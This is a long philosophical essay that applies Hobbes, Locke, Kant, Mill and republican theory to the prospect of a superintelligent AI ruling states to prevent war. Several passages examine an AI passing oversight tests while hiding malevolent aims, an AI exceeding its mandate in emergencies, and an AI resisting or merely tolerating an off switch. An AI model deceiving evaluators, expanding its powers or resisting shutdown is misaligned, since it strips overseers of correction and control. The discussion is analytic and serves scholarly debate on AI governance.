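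The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but are nowhere near agreeing on a common ruler. After their presidents met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The next exchange is due by November. An incident channel could help a government explain that a failure in its rival's data centre was not an attack.

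### Acting in the subjects' name

Hobbes thought a sovereign needs the right to rule as well as the power, and that this right comes from authorisation. He distinguished people who speak and act for themselves from those who represent somebody else. When people authorise a sovereign, they agree to treat everything it does as their own act. Sheridan (2011) points out in *Resisting the Scaffold* that a sovereign, unlike an actor performing a playwright's lines, decides for itself what to do in its subjects' name.

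Hobbes argued that subjects who have authorised their ruler cannot complain that it wrongs them. In the chapter of *Leviathan* on the liberty of subjects, he gives the example of King David, who had his innocent subject Uriah killed. Hobbes thought David had wronged God but not Uriah, because Uriah had given him the right to do as he pleased. By this reasoning, people who had authorised an AI would share responsibility for its errors, and an innocent person it punished could not call the punishment unjust.

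When people choose their ruler, they make the covenant with one another. The lecture notes *Main Ideas* call it "horizontal" because the sovereign is not a party to it. An AI that came to power this way would therefore have promised its subjects nothing. In practice, governments would sign the agreement without asking most of the people who would live under the AI. Hobbes would not have objected, because he held that when a defeated monarch submits to the victor, his subjects owe the victor obedience too, unless the monarch is a prisoner at the time.

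In another chapter of *Part II*, Hobbes says that conquest can also create a right to rule, but that the right comes from the promise the defeated make to obey in return for their lives and physical freedom. A promise made out of fear still counts, because people who choose a sovereign also act out of fear, in their case of one another. Liberals mean much more than this by consent. But Hobbes did require the victor to trust the defeated with their liberty. A captive in chains has no duty to obey, and may justly escape or even kill his master.

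### When subjects may disobey

Hobbes held that subjects must obey a sovereign only as long as it can protect them. If hackers disabled an AI sovereign, or a plague got past its defences, its subjects could look for another protector. The same rule could help an AI replace existing governments. Torres fears that states may become unable to protect their citizens from home-made plagues. If that happened and an AI could protect them, Hobbes would allow those citizens to transfer their obedience to it.

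Hobbes also argued that a sovereign's grant of liberty is void if it prevents the sovereign from protecting its subjects, unless the sovereign gives up power altogether. An AI might promise never to read private letters and later conclude that it could not stop a terrorist without reading them. On his view the promise would then be void, and the AI itself would judge whether it needed to read the letters. His theory therefore gives no support to the hope of limiting an AI sovereign with a list of guaranteed rights.

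Hobbes held that people keep the right to defend their own lives, even under a sovereign that protects them. A condemned man may resist his executioner, and no one has to kill himself, or confess to a crime without the promise of a pardon. But no one may resist the sovereign to defend another person, unless they all already face death for an earlier crime or revolt. Under these rules, if an AI sovereign decided to destroy an infected village to save a country, the villagers would be allowed to fight back, but their relatives in the next town would not be allowed to help them.

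Scholars disagree about how far this right extends. Curran (2006), in *Can rights curb the Hobbesian Sovereign?*, argues that it covers everything people need in order to live well, including control of their own bodies and freedom of movement. She cites Hobbes's statement that people must keep the right to things without which they cannot live, "or not live well". On Sheridan's narrower reading, people may resist a direct threat to their lives, but they may not judge for themselves whether the sovereign's policies serve peace and security. Sheridan's reading fits Hobbes's purpose better, because he wanted a sovereign to stop people from acting on their private judgements. On Curran's reading, people under an AI that kept them safe but confined could have good grounds to resist.

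### Hampton's objection and machine enforcers

In a passage that Curran quotes, Hampton concludes that the right of self-defence makes "the entire Hobbesian justification for absolute sovereignty invalid". People create a sovereign to protect their lives and cannot give up the right to defend themselves, so they must keep judging whether it is safer to obey. A human ruler's power consists of their obedience, because he relies on other people to fight, make arrests and pay taxes. He can therefore rule only while enough of them choose to obey, which means that they have lent him their power and can take it back.

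According to *Hampton's justificatory strategy (2012)*, Hobbes's argument for absolute rule treats sovereign and subject as master and slave, because subjects give up all their rights. Hampton thought Hobbes had recognised this problem and fallen back on a different kind of contract, in which the ruler is the people's agent and can be dismissed for serving them badly. But people may disagree about whether the ruler has served them badly, which brings back the difficulty Hobbes wanted to avoid.

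Suppose a king has 1,000 soldiers and needs at least 600 of them to keep control. Each obeys partly because he expects the others to. If 401 believe that enough of their comrades will refuse, they can bring the king down by refusing together, without having to win a battle or hold an election. The king knows this, so he has a reason not to give orders that would disgust most of his army.

An AI with an army of robots would need none of these soldiers. Hampton's objection would not apply to it, because its power would not depend on anyone's obedience. It would also avoid the problem, discussed by Zenzinger, that everyone wants the police to catch dangerous criminals but would prefer somebody else to take the risk. But its subjects would lose the protection that the king's soldiers provided. They would still have Hobbes's right to resist, but no realistic chance of success.

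People's ability to stop an AI sovereign by refusing to cooperate might disappear gradually if the AI needed human workers at first. As robots replaced those workers, more people would have to refuse together, until even a general strike made no difference. People might not know when that point had passed. A vote to install the AI while people could still stop it would show that they consented then, but their later obedience would not show that they still did.

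Robots could also take away the freedom that Hobbes thought subjects keep. He compared laws to artificial chains, which hold because breaking them is dangerous, not because it is difficult. A man who obeys the law for fear of punishment is still free, in Hobbes's sense, because he could break it. The Sysop that Yudkowsky imagined would make some crimes physically impossible. If it prevented only murder and left people free in other ways, they would hardly be prisoners. But an AI that trusted its subjects so little that it prevented everything it had not approved would be holding them captive, and Hobbes thought captives owe no obedience.

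## The liberal reply from limited government and self-development

Hobbes let subjects resist a ruler who tried to kill them, but liberals object to absolute power itself. John Locke, in *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), thought it too dangerous to live under. Immanuel Kant, in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), feared that a single world ruler would crush the freedom of separate peoples. John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), argued that even a perfect despot would make his subjects passive and dull. Proof that an AI was benevolent would answer much of Locke's worry and some of Kant's, but hardly any of Mill's.

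### Locke's lion

Locke mocked the idea that people would avoid polecats and foxes but think it safe to be eaten by a lion. He was comparing neighbours, who can each do only limited harm, with an absolute ruler, who commands everyone's combined strength.

Locke also thought that an absolute ruler never joins the society he governs. He argued that people form a political society when each gives up the power to enforce the law of nature for himself and lets a common legislature make laws "as the public good of the society shall require". An absolute ruler keeps that power, and if he robs a subject, no court can hear the case. The two are therefore still in a state of nature with each other, and the subject has lost the means to defend himself.

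Hobbes would reply that a court with power over the ruler would itself be the real sovereign. But in constitutional states, courts can strike down laws, legislatures can remove judges, and voters can replace legislators, so nobody has final authority over everything. The United States has divided power this way since 1789 and has had one civil war. Dividing power works, however, because each part of the government needs the others. It would not restrain an AI that could overpower all of them at once.

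Locke's comparison also depends on how much harm the foxes can do. A neighbour with a musket could kill a few people in 1690, whereas nine states now have nuclear weapons, and Torres fears that individuals will be able to engineer plagues. If one state or person could kill everybody, an absolute ruler might be the smaller danger. Locke's alternative, limited government, exists inside many countries but not above them. Someone who accepts his argument still has to explain what will protect countries from one another.

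Locke's argument about safety would fail if people knew that the ruler was benevolent, but it is hard to see how they could know this. His complaint that subjects have no court to appeal to would still be true, though it would matter less under a ruler that never wronged them.

Suppose people think an AI is 90% likely to be benevolent, and they test it while they can still switch it off. A benevolent AI always passes. A malevolent one that understands its situation passes 95% of the time. If the AI passes, the chance that it is benevolent rises only from 90% to about 90.5%. A year of good rule would be much better evidence, because a malevolent AI would no longer need to pretend, but by then nobody could remove it.

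Tests of how the AI reached its decisions might do better. If they caught a malevolent AI 99% of the time and never failed a benevolent one, a pass would raise the chance that the AI is benevolent from 90% to about 99.9%. But only a few specialists could run such tests, and many of them would probably work for the companies that built the AI. Everyone else would have to trust these specialists, who have the same human failings as any king.

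People would also need to know that the AI would stay benevolent. Kant remarked that nobody ruled better than the Roman emperors Titus and Marcus Aurelius, yet their successors, Domitian and Commodus, were unworthy. He concluded that examples of good government prove nothing about whether the form of government is good. A software update could end an AI's good rule just as a bad heir could end an emperor's.

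### Kant's universal monarchy

Kant noticed that every state, or its ruler, would like to create lasting peace by ruling the world. He argued that the resulting "universal monarchy" would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy, because laws grow weaker as a government's territory grows. He thought differences of language and religion help to keep peoples apart and also give them pretexts for war, but he expected advancing civilisation to lead to a peace based on lively competition. He contrasted this with the peace that a despot creates by sapping everyone's energy, in what he called "the graveyard of freedom".

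Kant expected a large government to have trouble enforcing its laws far away. In 1795 an order might take months to reach a distant province, where officials could ignore it. An AI could enforce its laws equally closely everywhere. But this could also allow a despotism to last, whereas the one Kant described would at least have fallen apart eventually.

Kant preferred a federation of free states that would protect its members' security and freedom without making laws for them. He hoped it would begin with one powerful republic and gradually spread. He expected republics to be cautious about war because the citizens who would have to fight and pay for it decide whether to start it. A king who treats the state as his property can declare war as casually as he would arrange "a pleasure party".

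Hobbes would have objected that such a league is a set of promises with nobody to enforce them, and Kant largely conceded this. Kant thought reason favours a world republic, but that states "reject in practice what is correct in theory". He warned that war could break out again at any time. It is encouraging that no two members of the European Union have fought each other, but the Union makes binding laws, and most of its members belong to a military alliance with the United States.

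*Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) discusses the despotism that might result from a world state established by coercion. It also stresses that, for Kant, the rights of states depend on the rights of the people in them. Read this way, his objection applies mainly to an AI that conquers the world, and less to one that free peoples choose to adopt.

Kant's idea of equality creates a problem even for an AI that people choose. Kant defined freedom under law as obeying only laws one could have consented to. A benevolent AI's laws might meet this condition, since almost anyone could consent to a ban on nuclear weapons. But Kant also held that nobody may bind others by a law without being bound by it too. He imagined a "great Aeon", the most sublime mind in the world apart from God, and could find no reason why the Aeon should have the right to command while he had only the duty to obey. A superintelligence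 would be much like this Aeon. Hobbes also denied that wisdom gives anyone a right to rule, but he thought people's need for protection was reason enough for one party to command and the rest to obey.

### Whether an enforcer can stay minimal

People disagree about religion, how to bring up children, and whether to eat meat. No amount of information seems likely to end these disagreements, so liberals want people to be able to live by their different views. Bostrom's discreet machine singleton would leave people this freedom. Bostrom adds that it might even increase diversity, "if doing so would promote its ability to achieve its goals". Liberals want a stronger guarantee than this, because they think people have a right to live differently whether or not their ruler finds it useful.

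Even a single rule against war would draw the AI into politics, because it could not apply the rule to a secession without affecting who governs the province. Suppose a province declares independence and the government sends troops. If the AI treats this as a war and stops both sides, the province in effect wins, because the government can no longer hold it. If the AI treats it as a police matter and stands aside, the stronger side wins, and a tyrant can call a massacre police work. If the AI disarms only rebels, it protects every existing government from its own people.

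Kant faced a similar problem when he proposed that no state should forcibly interfere in another's constitution or government. He allowed outsiders to help one side once a rebellion had split a country in two, with each part claiming the whole. Until then, they had to leave the people to struggle with their "internal disease". An AI could follow this rule, but it would have to tolerate some civil wars and decide when a country had split.

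Preventing war also means stopping people from preparing for it. Suppose an AI decides whether to forbid an activity by multiplying the chance that it will lead to a war by the number of people that war would kill. The table shows the result for a war that would kill 100 million people, using invented probabilities.

| Activity | Chance that it leads to the war | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Building missiles in secret | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
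| Running a private gene-editing laboratory | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Founding a party to reconquer a lost province | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| Starting an encrypted discussion group | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

If the AI cares only about preventing deaths in war, it has a reason to forbid all four. Greater intelligence could make it more intrusive, because it would notice small risks that a human government would miss. Restricting its mandate to preventing war therefore wouldn't be enough to limit its interference. The AI would also need to value freedom enough to accept some risk of war, and somebody would have to decide how much risk to accept.

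Its designers could instead give it a fixed list of powers. It might be allowed to destroy nuclear weapons and stop armies at borders, but never to interfere with speech, religion or elections. Bills of rights limit human governments in much the same way. But the AI would then have to let some preventable disasters happen. A party that planned a genocide could campaign and recruit freely until its forces moved. A fixed list would also omit weapons nobody had thought of. If the AI could add them itself, the list would no longer limit it. Kant called a government despotic if it carries out laws it made itself. To avoid despotism in this sense, somebody other than the AI would have to write the list and be able to change it.

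A short list of rules can also be oppressive if the AI enforces it too strictly. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) warns of "perfect enforcement", in which cheap monitoring leads to punishment for minor offences that officials used to overlook. Its example is Tesla's driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police often ignore this, but American regulators could see that the software did it routinely, and Tesla had to recall the update in 2022. Strict enforcement may also expose bad laws and lead to reform, as the paper acknowledges, but only if people can still change them.

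### Mill's good despot

An old saying held that despotism would be the best form of government if one could be sure of a good despot. Mill thought this took a great deal for granted, since the despot would have to follow every branch of government in every district, with no more hours in the day than anyone else. But he was willing to suppose that a ruler "of superhuman mental activity" could do it, and then asked, "What sort of human beings can be formed under such a regimen?"

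1. Under absolute power, people have no say in their collective affairs.
2. Most people develop their judgement only when they expect to use it for some practical purpose.
3. People care about what they act for, so someone with nothing to do for his country will not care about it.
4. Under even the best despot, people's judgement and public spirit will therefore decline.
5. The most important part of good government is the improvement of the people themselves.
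6. A good despotism is therefore not good government.

The second premise is too strong. Computers can beat every human at chess, yet people still study the game for years. Mill allowed for a few people who enjoy thinking for its own sake, and for the practical intelligence that everyone needs in private life. He thought everybody else would understand politics only as well as someone who has never handled a tool understands a trade. Chess does not quite refute him, because the players still decide who wins the tournament. Far fewer would train for a tournament in which a computer chose every move and they could only make suggestions.

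The decline Mill predicted is plausible, but his historical evidence for it is weak. He claimed that nations such as Greece and Rome would sink within a few generations into the condition of an "Oriental people". That claim reflects the prejudices of his time rather than a careful comparison of similar peoples under different governments.

Hobbes would reply that people cannot develop their faculties if they are killed, and have little chance to do so if they live in fear of war. Mill accepted part of this. In an extreme emergency, he would allow a free people to appoint a temporary dictator, as long as the dictator used all his power to remove the obstacles to their freedom. Mill's examples were Solon and Pittacus, lawgivers of ancient Greece. Chiu and Taylor explain in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* that Mill sometimes also accepted an enlightened despot who would prepare people for democracy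 by cultivating virtues such as obedience and industriousness.

Goertzel's AI Nanny would fail Mill's test because it would hand power to another AI after 200 years. To pass, an AI would have to help people build courts, inspectorates and treaties that could keep the peace without it, and then give up power. Somebody would have to decide when people were ready to govern themselves. Mill defended British rule in India by arguing that Indians were not ready, which shows how easily a ruler can postpone the handover.

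### A ruler that forbids only war

Mill's first premise mostly doesn't hold for an AI that forbids war and leaves all other politics to people. They would lose control of defence and much of foreign policy, but they would still elect governments and argue about taxes, schools and hospitals. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and Iceland has never had a large one, yet both are healthy democracies. Mill wrote, in a passage that LSE's *Week 17* sets for students, that taking part "even in the smallest public function" is useful. By that standard, people under such an AI would keep many of the benefits of self-government.

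But Costa Ricans chose to give up their army and could create another. Mill considered a case closer to life under the AI, in which a despot keeps absolute power in reserve but allows a free press, local self-government and elected councils. Mill argued that sooner or later a majority will oppose the despot. If the despot gives way, he is only a constitutional king. If he doesn't, he must either suppress the opposition or face a lasting quarrel with his people, which Mill expected him to lose.

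Like Mill's despot, an AI that forbids only war would have to choose whether to give way to public opinion if, for example, 80% of a country's voters wanted to send troops to stop a massacre next door. It would no longer be preventing war if it gave way, but if it refused, it would have to either let the killing continue or stop the massacre itself, which would take it beyond policing borders. Unlike the despot, it could never be forced to give way. Mill added that people under such a despot could not forget that they held their freedom "on sufferance", a complaint that is central to the republican case.

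The ban could also affect the politics still left to people. Kant expected citizens to be cautious about war because they would suffer for it. If an AI prevented every war, a politician could win votes by promising to reconquer a lost province, knowing that nobody would have to fight for it. Neighbouring countries would also have less reason to compromise. This might do little harm while the AI lasted, but if it broke down after a century, people would have to settle old quarrels without any experience of doing so.

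Mill thought something similar happened in Rome, where nearly two generations of mild rule under Augustus left people without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius. He concluded that in a civilised country a good despotism is more harmful than a bad one. This conclusion depends on rebellion having some chance of success, because under an AI that nobody could defeat, a rebellious people would be no safer than a docile one. Mill's comparison therefore fits an AI that might fail or withdraw better than one that would rule permanently.

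### The narrow corridor and the bounded leviathan

Some liberals want to use AI to strengthen enforcement but leave final authority with people. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Samuel Hammond imagines cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People could get used to living without privacy, line their walls and underwear with lead, or create an "x-ray Leviathan" to inspect everyone's glasses. They could not just agree not to use the glasses, because they would face a prisoner's dilemma. Hammond fears that AI will push liberal democracies towards a worldwide surveillance state or towards collapse.

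The second Foundation for American Innovation essay argues that liberty has depended on strong governments as well as limited ones, because only a capable state can enforce people's rights. It also argues that the size of government depends on how hard monitoring is. Hammond cites Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who found that railways and telegraphs helped the American federal bureaucracy grow between 1817 and 1905 by making distant officials easier to supervise. AI could make monitoring much easier still.

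In the third Foundation for American Innovation essay, Hammond calls for a "constrained AI Leviathan", in which political leaders quickly adapt institutions to AI and find a new balance between central and local power. Some writers on AI governance call his idea a "bounded leviathan", meaning an enforcer that humans still control. Hammond leaves the details for a later essay and describes what might happen if the American government fails to adapt. In his scenario, many cities are run like companies by the 2040s, and few people leave them without private security except to travel between safe areas.

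Bullock and colleagues, who include Hammond, use the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The corridor lies between an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect rights, and a "despotic Leviathan", a state that suppresses society. Freedom survives only in the corridor, where state and society are strong enough to check each other. Both keep trying to gain power, and new technology can shift the balance of power between them.

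AI could tip it in either direction. A government could use AI to watch everyone, while private groups could use it to hide money or overwhelm officials with more activity than they can follow. Bullock and colleagues recommend technical safeguards, privacy-enhancing technologies and institutions that combine AI with meaningful human oversight. They admire Community Notes on the social network X, where users add context to misleading posts. Its algorithm gives more weight to notes supported by users at both ends of the political spectrum, and anyone can inspect the code.

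An AI sovereign would fall outside the corridor even if it ruled kindly, because society could not resist it. A bounded leviathan could inspect arsenals and detect secret weapons, but people would have to be able to overrule it, which brings back the human partiality that an AI sovereign was supposed to remove.

The seriousness of this objection depends on how people share control. Suppose nine states vote on whether the enforcer should act. In any dispute, each has a 20% chance of putting its own interests first and voting the wrong way. The results below assume that the states vote independently.

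| Votes needed to act | Chance of acting when it should not | Chance of failing to act when it should |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | almost 0% |
| 5 | 2% | 2% |
| 7 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 9 | almost 0% | 87% |

A single state with the same bias would be wrong 20% of the time, so a simple majority of nine removes most of the partiality. But if five of the nine are allies that always vote together, they decide every case, and the error rate returns to 20%. Requiring more votes would protect the other four from misuse, but would also let a small group shield an aggressor. The United Nations Security Council has this problem in an extreme form, since any one of its five permanent members can block action. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution against its own invasion of Ukraine.

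Voting also takes time, and an attack might be over in minutes. The nine states could let the AI act alone for a day and require their approval after that. But the AI might be able to make itself sovereign within a day, so this design also depends on it being willing to stop. By Hobbes's standard, the states with votes would be the real sovereign, so states would have a reason to fight over who got a vote. A state that lost such a contest could at least hope to win a later one, as long as humans were still in control.

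## The republican reply that a kind master is still a master

Mill's complaint that people under a restrained despot hold their freedom "on sufferance" leads to a different objection. Republicans, in the philosophical sense, think that anyone who lives at another's mercy is unfree, however well the other behaves. Mill worried about what a good despot does to people's characters, but republicans would object even if their characters stayed the same. The republican tradition runs from the Roman republic to the English and American revolutions, and the philosopher Philip Pettit is its leading modern defender.

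### Liberty and the doorkeeper

Hobbes thought that people are free as long as nothing stops them from doing what they want to do. Philip Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, points out that this demands little. On this view, a threat of punishment doesn't make anyone unfree, because it leaves the act possible, and an obstacle matters only if it blocks the option a person actually prefers. Pettit thinks an objection by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin is devastating to the second point. If Hobbes were right, a prisoner who longed to escape could free himself by learning to like prison. On Hobbes's view, an AI that was good at changing people's wishes could likewise free a whole population without removing any of the restrictions on them.

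Berlin compared a person's options to doors. In his view, people are free if nobody interferes with any of the doors, including those they don't want to use. Pettit imagines that every door is open but a doorkeeper can shut any of them whenever he likes, so people walk through only because he lets them. Pettit calls this "standby control", and republicans hold that it takes away freedom even if the doorkeeper never shuts a door.

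The table applies the three views to an AI over which people have no control.

| What the AI does | Hobbes | Berlin | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks a door that someone wants to use | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |
| Locks a door that nobody wants to use | Free | Unfree | Unfree |
| Fines anyone who uses a door | Free | Unfree | Unfree |
| Does nothing, but could lock any door at will | Free | Free | Unfree |

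### The slave of a kind owner

Republicans usually test these views on an example that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, in which a slave owner has a legal right to whip his slaves but generally leaves them alone. If freedom is the absence of interference, these slaves are fairly free, and freer than the slaves of a cruel owner. On this view, a slave also becomes freer as he learns to read his master's moods and stay in favour. Republicans accept that his life improves but deny that he becomes freer. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

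Republicans make the same point about colonies. Suppose an empire has absolute power over a colony but hardly bothers to govern it. The colonists win independence and elect a government that passes many more laws. They now face more interference, yet most people would say they have gained political freedom. The eighteenth-century writer Joseph Priestley thought the lightly governed American colonies lived in servitude, because a parliament that could take one penny from them could also take their last penny.

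Under Pettit's 1997 definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could otherwise make. He calls interference arbitrary when the people subject to it do not control it, whether or not it is random or unjust. In one of his examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can stop her from drinking tonight, but he does not dominate her, because he is acting on her instructions. Pettit thinks a state can tax and punish its citizens without dominating them if they share equally in controlling it.

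Some republicans use a looser test, on which power is not arbitrary if it is reliably controlled by effective rules that everyone knows, whoever made them. An AI that published its rules and always kept them would still fail this test if it could drop them whenever it chose, because the rules would not reliably control it.

Critics such as Robert Goodin, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer suspect that republicans are really concerned with security. On this view, the trouble with a kind owner is that he might lose his temper, go bankrupt or die. Pettit replies that making a master kinder is different from making him less of a master. This dispute is hard to settle with human masters because they always pose some risk of interference, whereas a perfectly reliable AI would be a master that posed none.

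### Sparrow's argument

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue from four premises that nobody should hope for this.

1. People should want to be free.
2. Nobody is free while someone else can interfere in their choices at will.
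3. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in people's choices without regard to their interests.
4. That capacity amounts to domination, whether or not the AI ever uses it.
5. Therefore, people living under a friendly superintelligence would be unfree, and solving the alignment problem would not free them.

Sparrow takes the third premise from the writers he criticises. Bostrom and Yudkowsky worry about making AI friendly because they think a superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. Someone who thinks people could restrain a superintelligence has less reason to accept Sparrow's argument, but also less reason to expect it to impose peace on armed states.

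Sparrow argues that people would not be free under a friendly AI, even if it asked them what they wanted and then did it. On this view, power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". A government must justify itself to its citizens, and if its reasons don't convince them, they must be able to stop it, by overthrowing it as a last resort. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, even though it could explain itself better than any government.

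Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test" of whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. He expects people to flatter a superintelligence in case it turned against them, as pets try to please their owners. He thinks many women and employees already know what it is like to guess at the wishes of someone who could hurt them.

The comparison with pets is too harsh for some versions of the AI sovereign. One that gave people reasons, left them to run their own countries and forbade only war would be more like the empire that neglects its colony. But republicans consider the people of that colony unfree too, so their argument doesn't depend on the comparison with pets.

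Sparrow concludes that the danger of creating a superintelligence is a strong reason to stop research that might lead to one. He allows that people may sometimes be right to agree to become an AI's pets, but only if the benefits are spectacular. Preventing a nuclear war that would otherwise happen might qualify. He therefore leaves open whether peace would be worth the loss of freedom under an AI sovereign.

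### Luck's comparison with God

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Morgan Luck (2024) asks what happens to Sparrow's argument if God takes the place of the AI. God could interfere in anyone's choices, perhaps only for their good, but people could not control this interference, overthrow God or meet God as an equal. If Sparrow is right, people should hope that God does not exist, even a perfectly good God who never intervenes. Luck expects many people to find this hard to accept.

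Luck accepts that God and a friendly AI would both dominate people, however good they are, but he rejects the first premise, that people should want to be free. In his example, humanity grows rich and decadent with the help of a friendly AI, and decides to attack alien civilisations that might one day threaten its comforts. If the AI cannot act against human interests, humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. If it can, it prevents the attack. Luck thinks the second future is better, although the AI dominates people in it. He concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as they can be while something remains able to stop them for the right reasons.

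Luck finds support in the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that children need care and intimacy, which parents cannot give without some unchecked power over them. Luck uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, not to suggest that adults are like children.

His reply partly succeeds. The alien example shows that people might have good reason to accept a master to protect others, and this fits an AI sovereign well, because its main task would be to stop states from killing one another's people. But Luck also says that if the right kind of AI turned out to be bad, the loss of freedom would not be the reason, which does not follow. A patient may be right to have a leg amputated to save his life, but he has still lost a leg. The alien example gives people no reason to stop wanting freedom, though it does show that wanting freedom doesn't always require them to reject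 every master, which is a problem for a different step in the argument.

The comparison with God will also persuade only people who would welcome God's rule. A consistent republican could say that God would be a master too. The cases differ as well, because people would have to decide whether to build the AI, a choice they don't face with God.

Luck notes that Pettit once wondered whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain the republic he described. Pettit was writing about how easily human officials abuse power, so the remark is weak evidence that he would accept a machine as ruler.

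*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh's view that a superintelligence would have powers people have traditionally ascribed to gods. That supports the half of Luck's comparison about power, but the half about values is less secure. The article cites Luck when discussing the hope that a superintelligence would adopt the values people would hold if they were impartial and fully rational, and objects that an AI might recognise those values without acting on them. Luck is also not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of master.

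### An AI that is certain never to interfere

Suppose people somehow knew that an AI would never interfere with them. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he thinks people would still be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. Yet several of the evils he describes would disappear. Nobody would need to flatter the AI or worry about how it would react to their plans, and only the inequality would remain.

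By Pettit's standard, people would be freer under an elected government that wrongly interferes with 1% of its citizens every year than under the AI, since they could vote the government out. Many of them might still prefer the AI. Republicans can accept this preference, because they don't have to hold that freedom is the only thing worth having.

But an AI that never interfered could not stop a war. At most, a sovereign could refrain from interfering wrongly, and somebody would have to decide what counts as wrong. If the AI decides, its subjects depend on its judgement every day.

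Sparrow treats an AI that could not even want to act against human interests as a separate case. He thinks it would preserve people's freedom, but he worries that a machine with such fixed limits might not count as an agent, that nobody may be able to build one, and that its fixed idea of human interests might come to differ from what people actually want. Luck answers the first worry by pointing out that a decent person may be unable to want to torture a child for fun but is still an agent.

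The third doubt is the most serious for a republican. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that if an AI's built-in norms coerce people, whoever defined those norms is the primary coercer. Fixing an AI's desires in place might therefore free people from the machine's will but leave them subject to its designers' will, possibly long after the designers have died.

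### An AI that keeps to a mandate

The subjects could write the norms themselves. If the world's voters ordered an AI to destroy any nuclear weapon it found, and its design prevented it from doing anything else, it would hold its power much as Bob holds Andrea's keys.

Unlike Andrea, who binds only herself, the voters also bind the people they outvoted. Republicans accept this in ordinary lawmaking, as long as everyone has an equal share of control and the losers can try again. Andrea can also get her keys back the next day, whereas a mandate written in 2050 could still bind people born in 2100, who had no part in it. To them it would be somebody else's will unless they could change it. If they could change it whenever they liked, Hobbes would say that they were sovereign and the AI was their servant.

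Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a similar design in which a superintelligence has authority over a limited task, such as checking treaty compliance, and human governments keep every power they have not delegated. Humans can override the AI, and its authority lapses unless they renew it. Rost assumes that the AI honestly tries to do its job.

Rost still expects the mandate to grow. Legislatures that see the AI doing well may give it more tasks. In an emergency it may exceed its powers, and people may approve afterwards because it succeeded. The limits of a task can also be unclear, as they are with a mandate to prevent war. People might vote for each extension and still end up with a ruler they never meant to have. Rost thinks independent reviewers could help enforce the limits. But he doubts that better institutions can prevent domination when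 the gap in ability is so large and permanent, and he thinks republicans would need new theory to deal with it.

### An AI with an off switch

Central banks have great power that voters do not directly control. Rost argues that they avoid dominating people partly because legislators can change their mandate. Legislators can also look at the inflation figures, question a bank's officials and appoint new ones. People would find it much harder to judge a superintelligence, since they might not understand its explanations or be able to work out what would have happened without it. Rost concludes that a formal right to override it is not enough if people cannot use that right in practice.

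It is also unclear why an AI stronger than everyone else would let people switch it off. Rost describes three possibilities: the AI might value being open to correction, it might be built so that it cannot resist, or it might be too weak to resist. Nobody has shown how to achieve the second in an AI that capable, and the third contradicts the assumption that the AI is superintelligent. Rost adds that an AI might reason its way to accepting correction because it needs human trust to govern well. But if the switch works only because the AI allows it to, people still have a master by Pettit's test.

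A working off switch would restrain the AI only to the extent that people could live without it. Suppose life is worth 100 to people under the AI but would be worth only 40 if they switched it off, because it runs the hospitals and power stations. It could take almost 60 from them before they would gain by switching it off. If they kept enough doctors, engineers and judges to make life without it worth 90, it could take only about 10. They could therefore become freer without weakening the AI.

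They would also need to share control of the switch. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, warn that if some humans controlled a highly capable AI, power would be more concentrated than ever. If one government or company controlled the switch, it would just replace the machine as master.

### The override dilemma

An AI sovereign dominates people if they cannot override it, but if they can, rivals may no longer trust it to enforce their bargains.

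In the ten-year dispute described earlier, state A will soon be much weaker than state B. War now is worth 4.5 to A and a guaranteed equal split is worth 5, so A should accept an AI that can guarantee the split. But if B persuaded voters to switch the AI off after a year, A would have received only 0.5 by then and, being weaker, could count on only another 1.3, for a total of 1.8. A should therefore fight before the AI takes over if it thinks the chance of this is more than about 16%.

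A notice period would help a little. If the AI stayed in power for four years after a vote to remove it, A would get 3 instead of 1.8 and could tolerate a 25% chance of such a vote. But people who voted to remove a cruel AI would also have to live under it for four more years.

A state that wants to break a bargain may not be able to win the vote, so the rules for using the switch matter. In the example of the three countries that share a river, the large one has two-thirds of the people but uses only a fifth of the water, while the small one uses half. They disarm, and an AI guarantees each its present share.

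| Votes needed to switch off the AI | Who has them | What happens to the bargain |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of all people | The large country alone | The large country can escape it and demand more water |
| Two of the three countries | Any pair | The large and middle countries can escape it and take a third of the water each |
| All three countries | Nobody without the others | It is safe, but the small country can keep an AI that mistreats the other two |

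None of these rules gives every country both a secure bargain and protection from the ruler. A group is protected from the AI only if it can help remove the AI, and the group can then use the same power to escape its own promises. This problem is mild when a single small state cheats, because the rest of the world can easily outvote it, but severe for bargains between great powers with many allies or between a rich minority and a poor majority.

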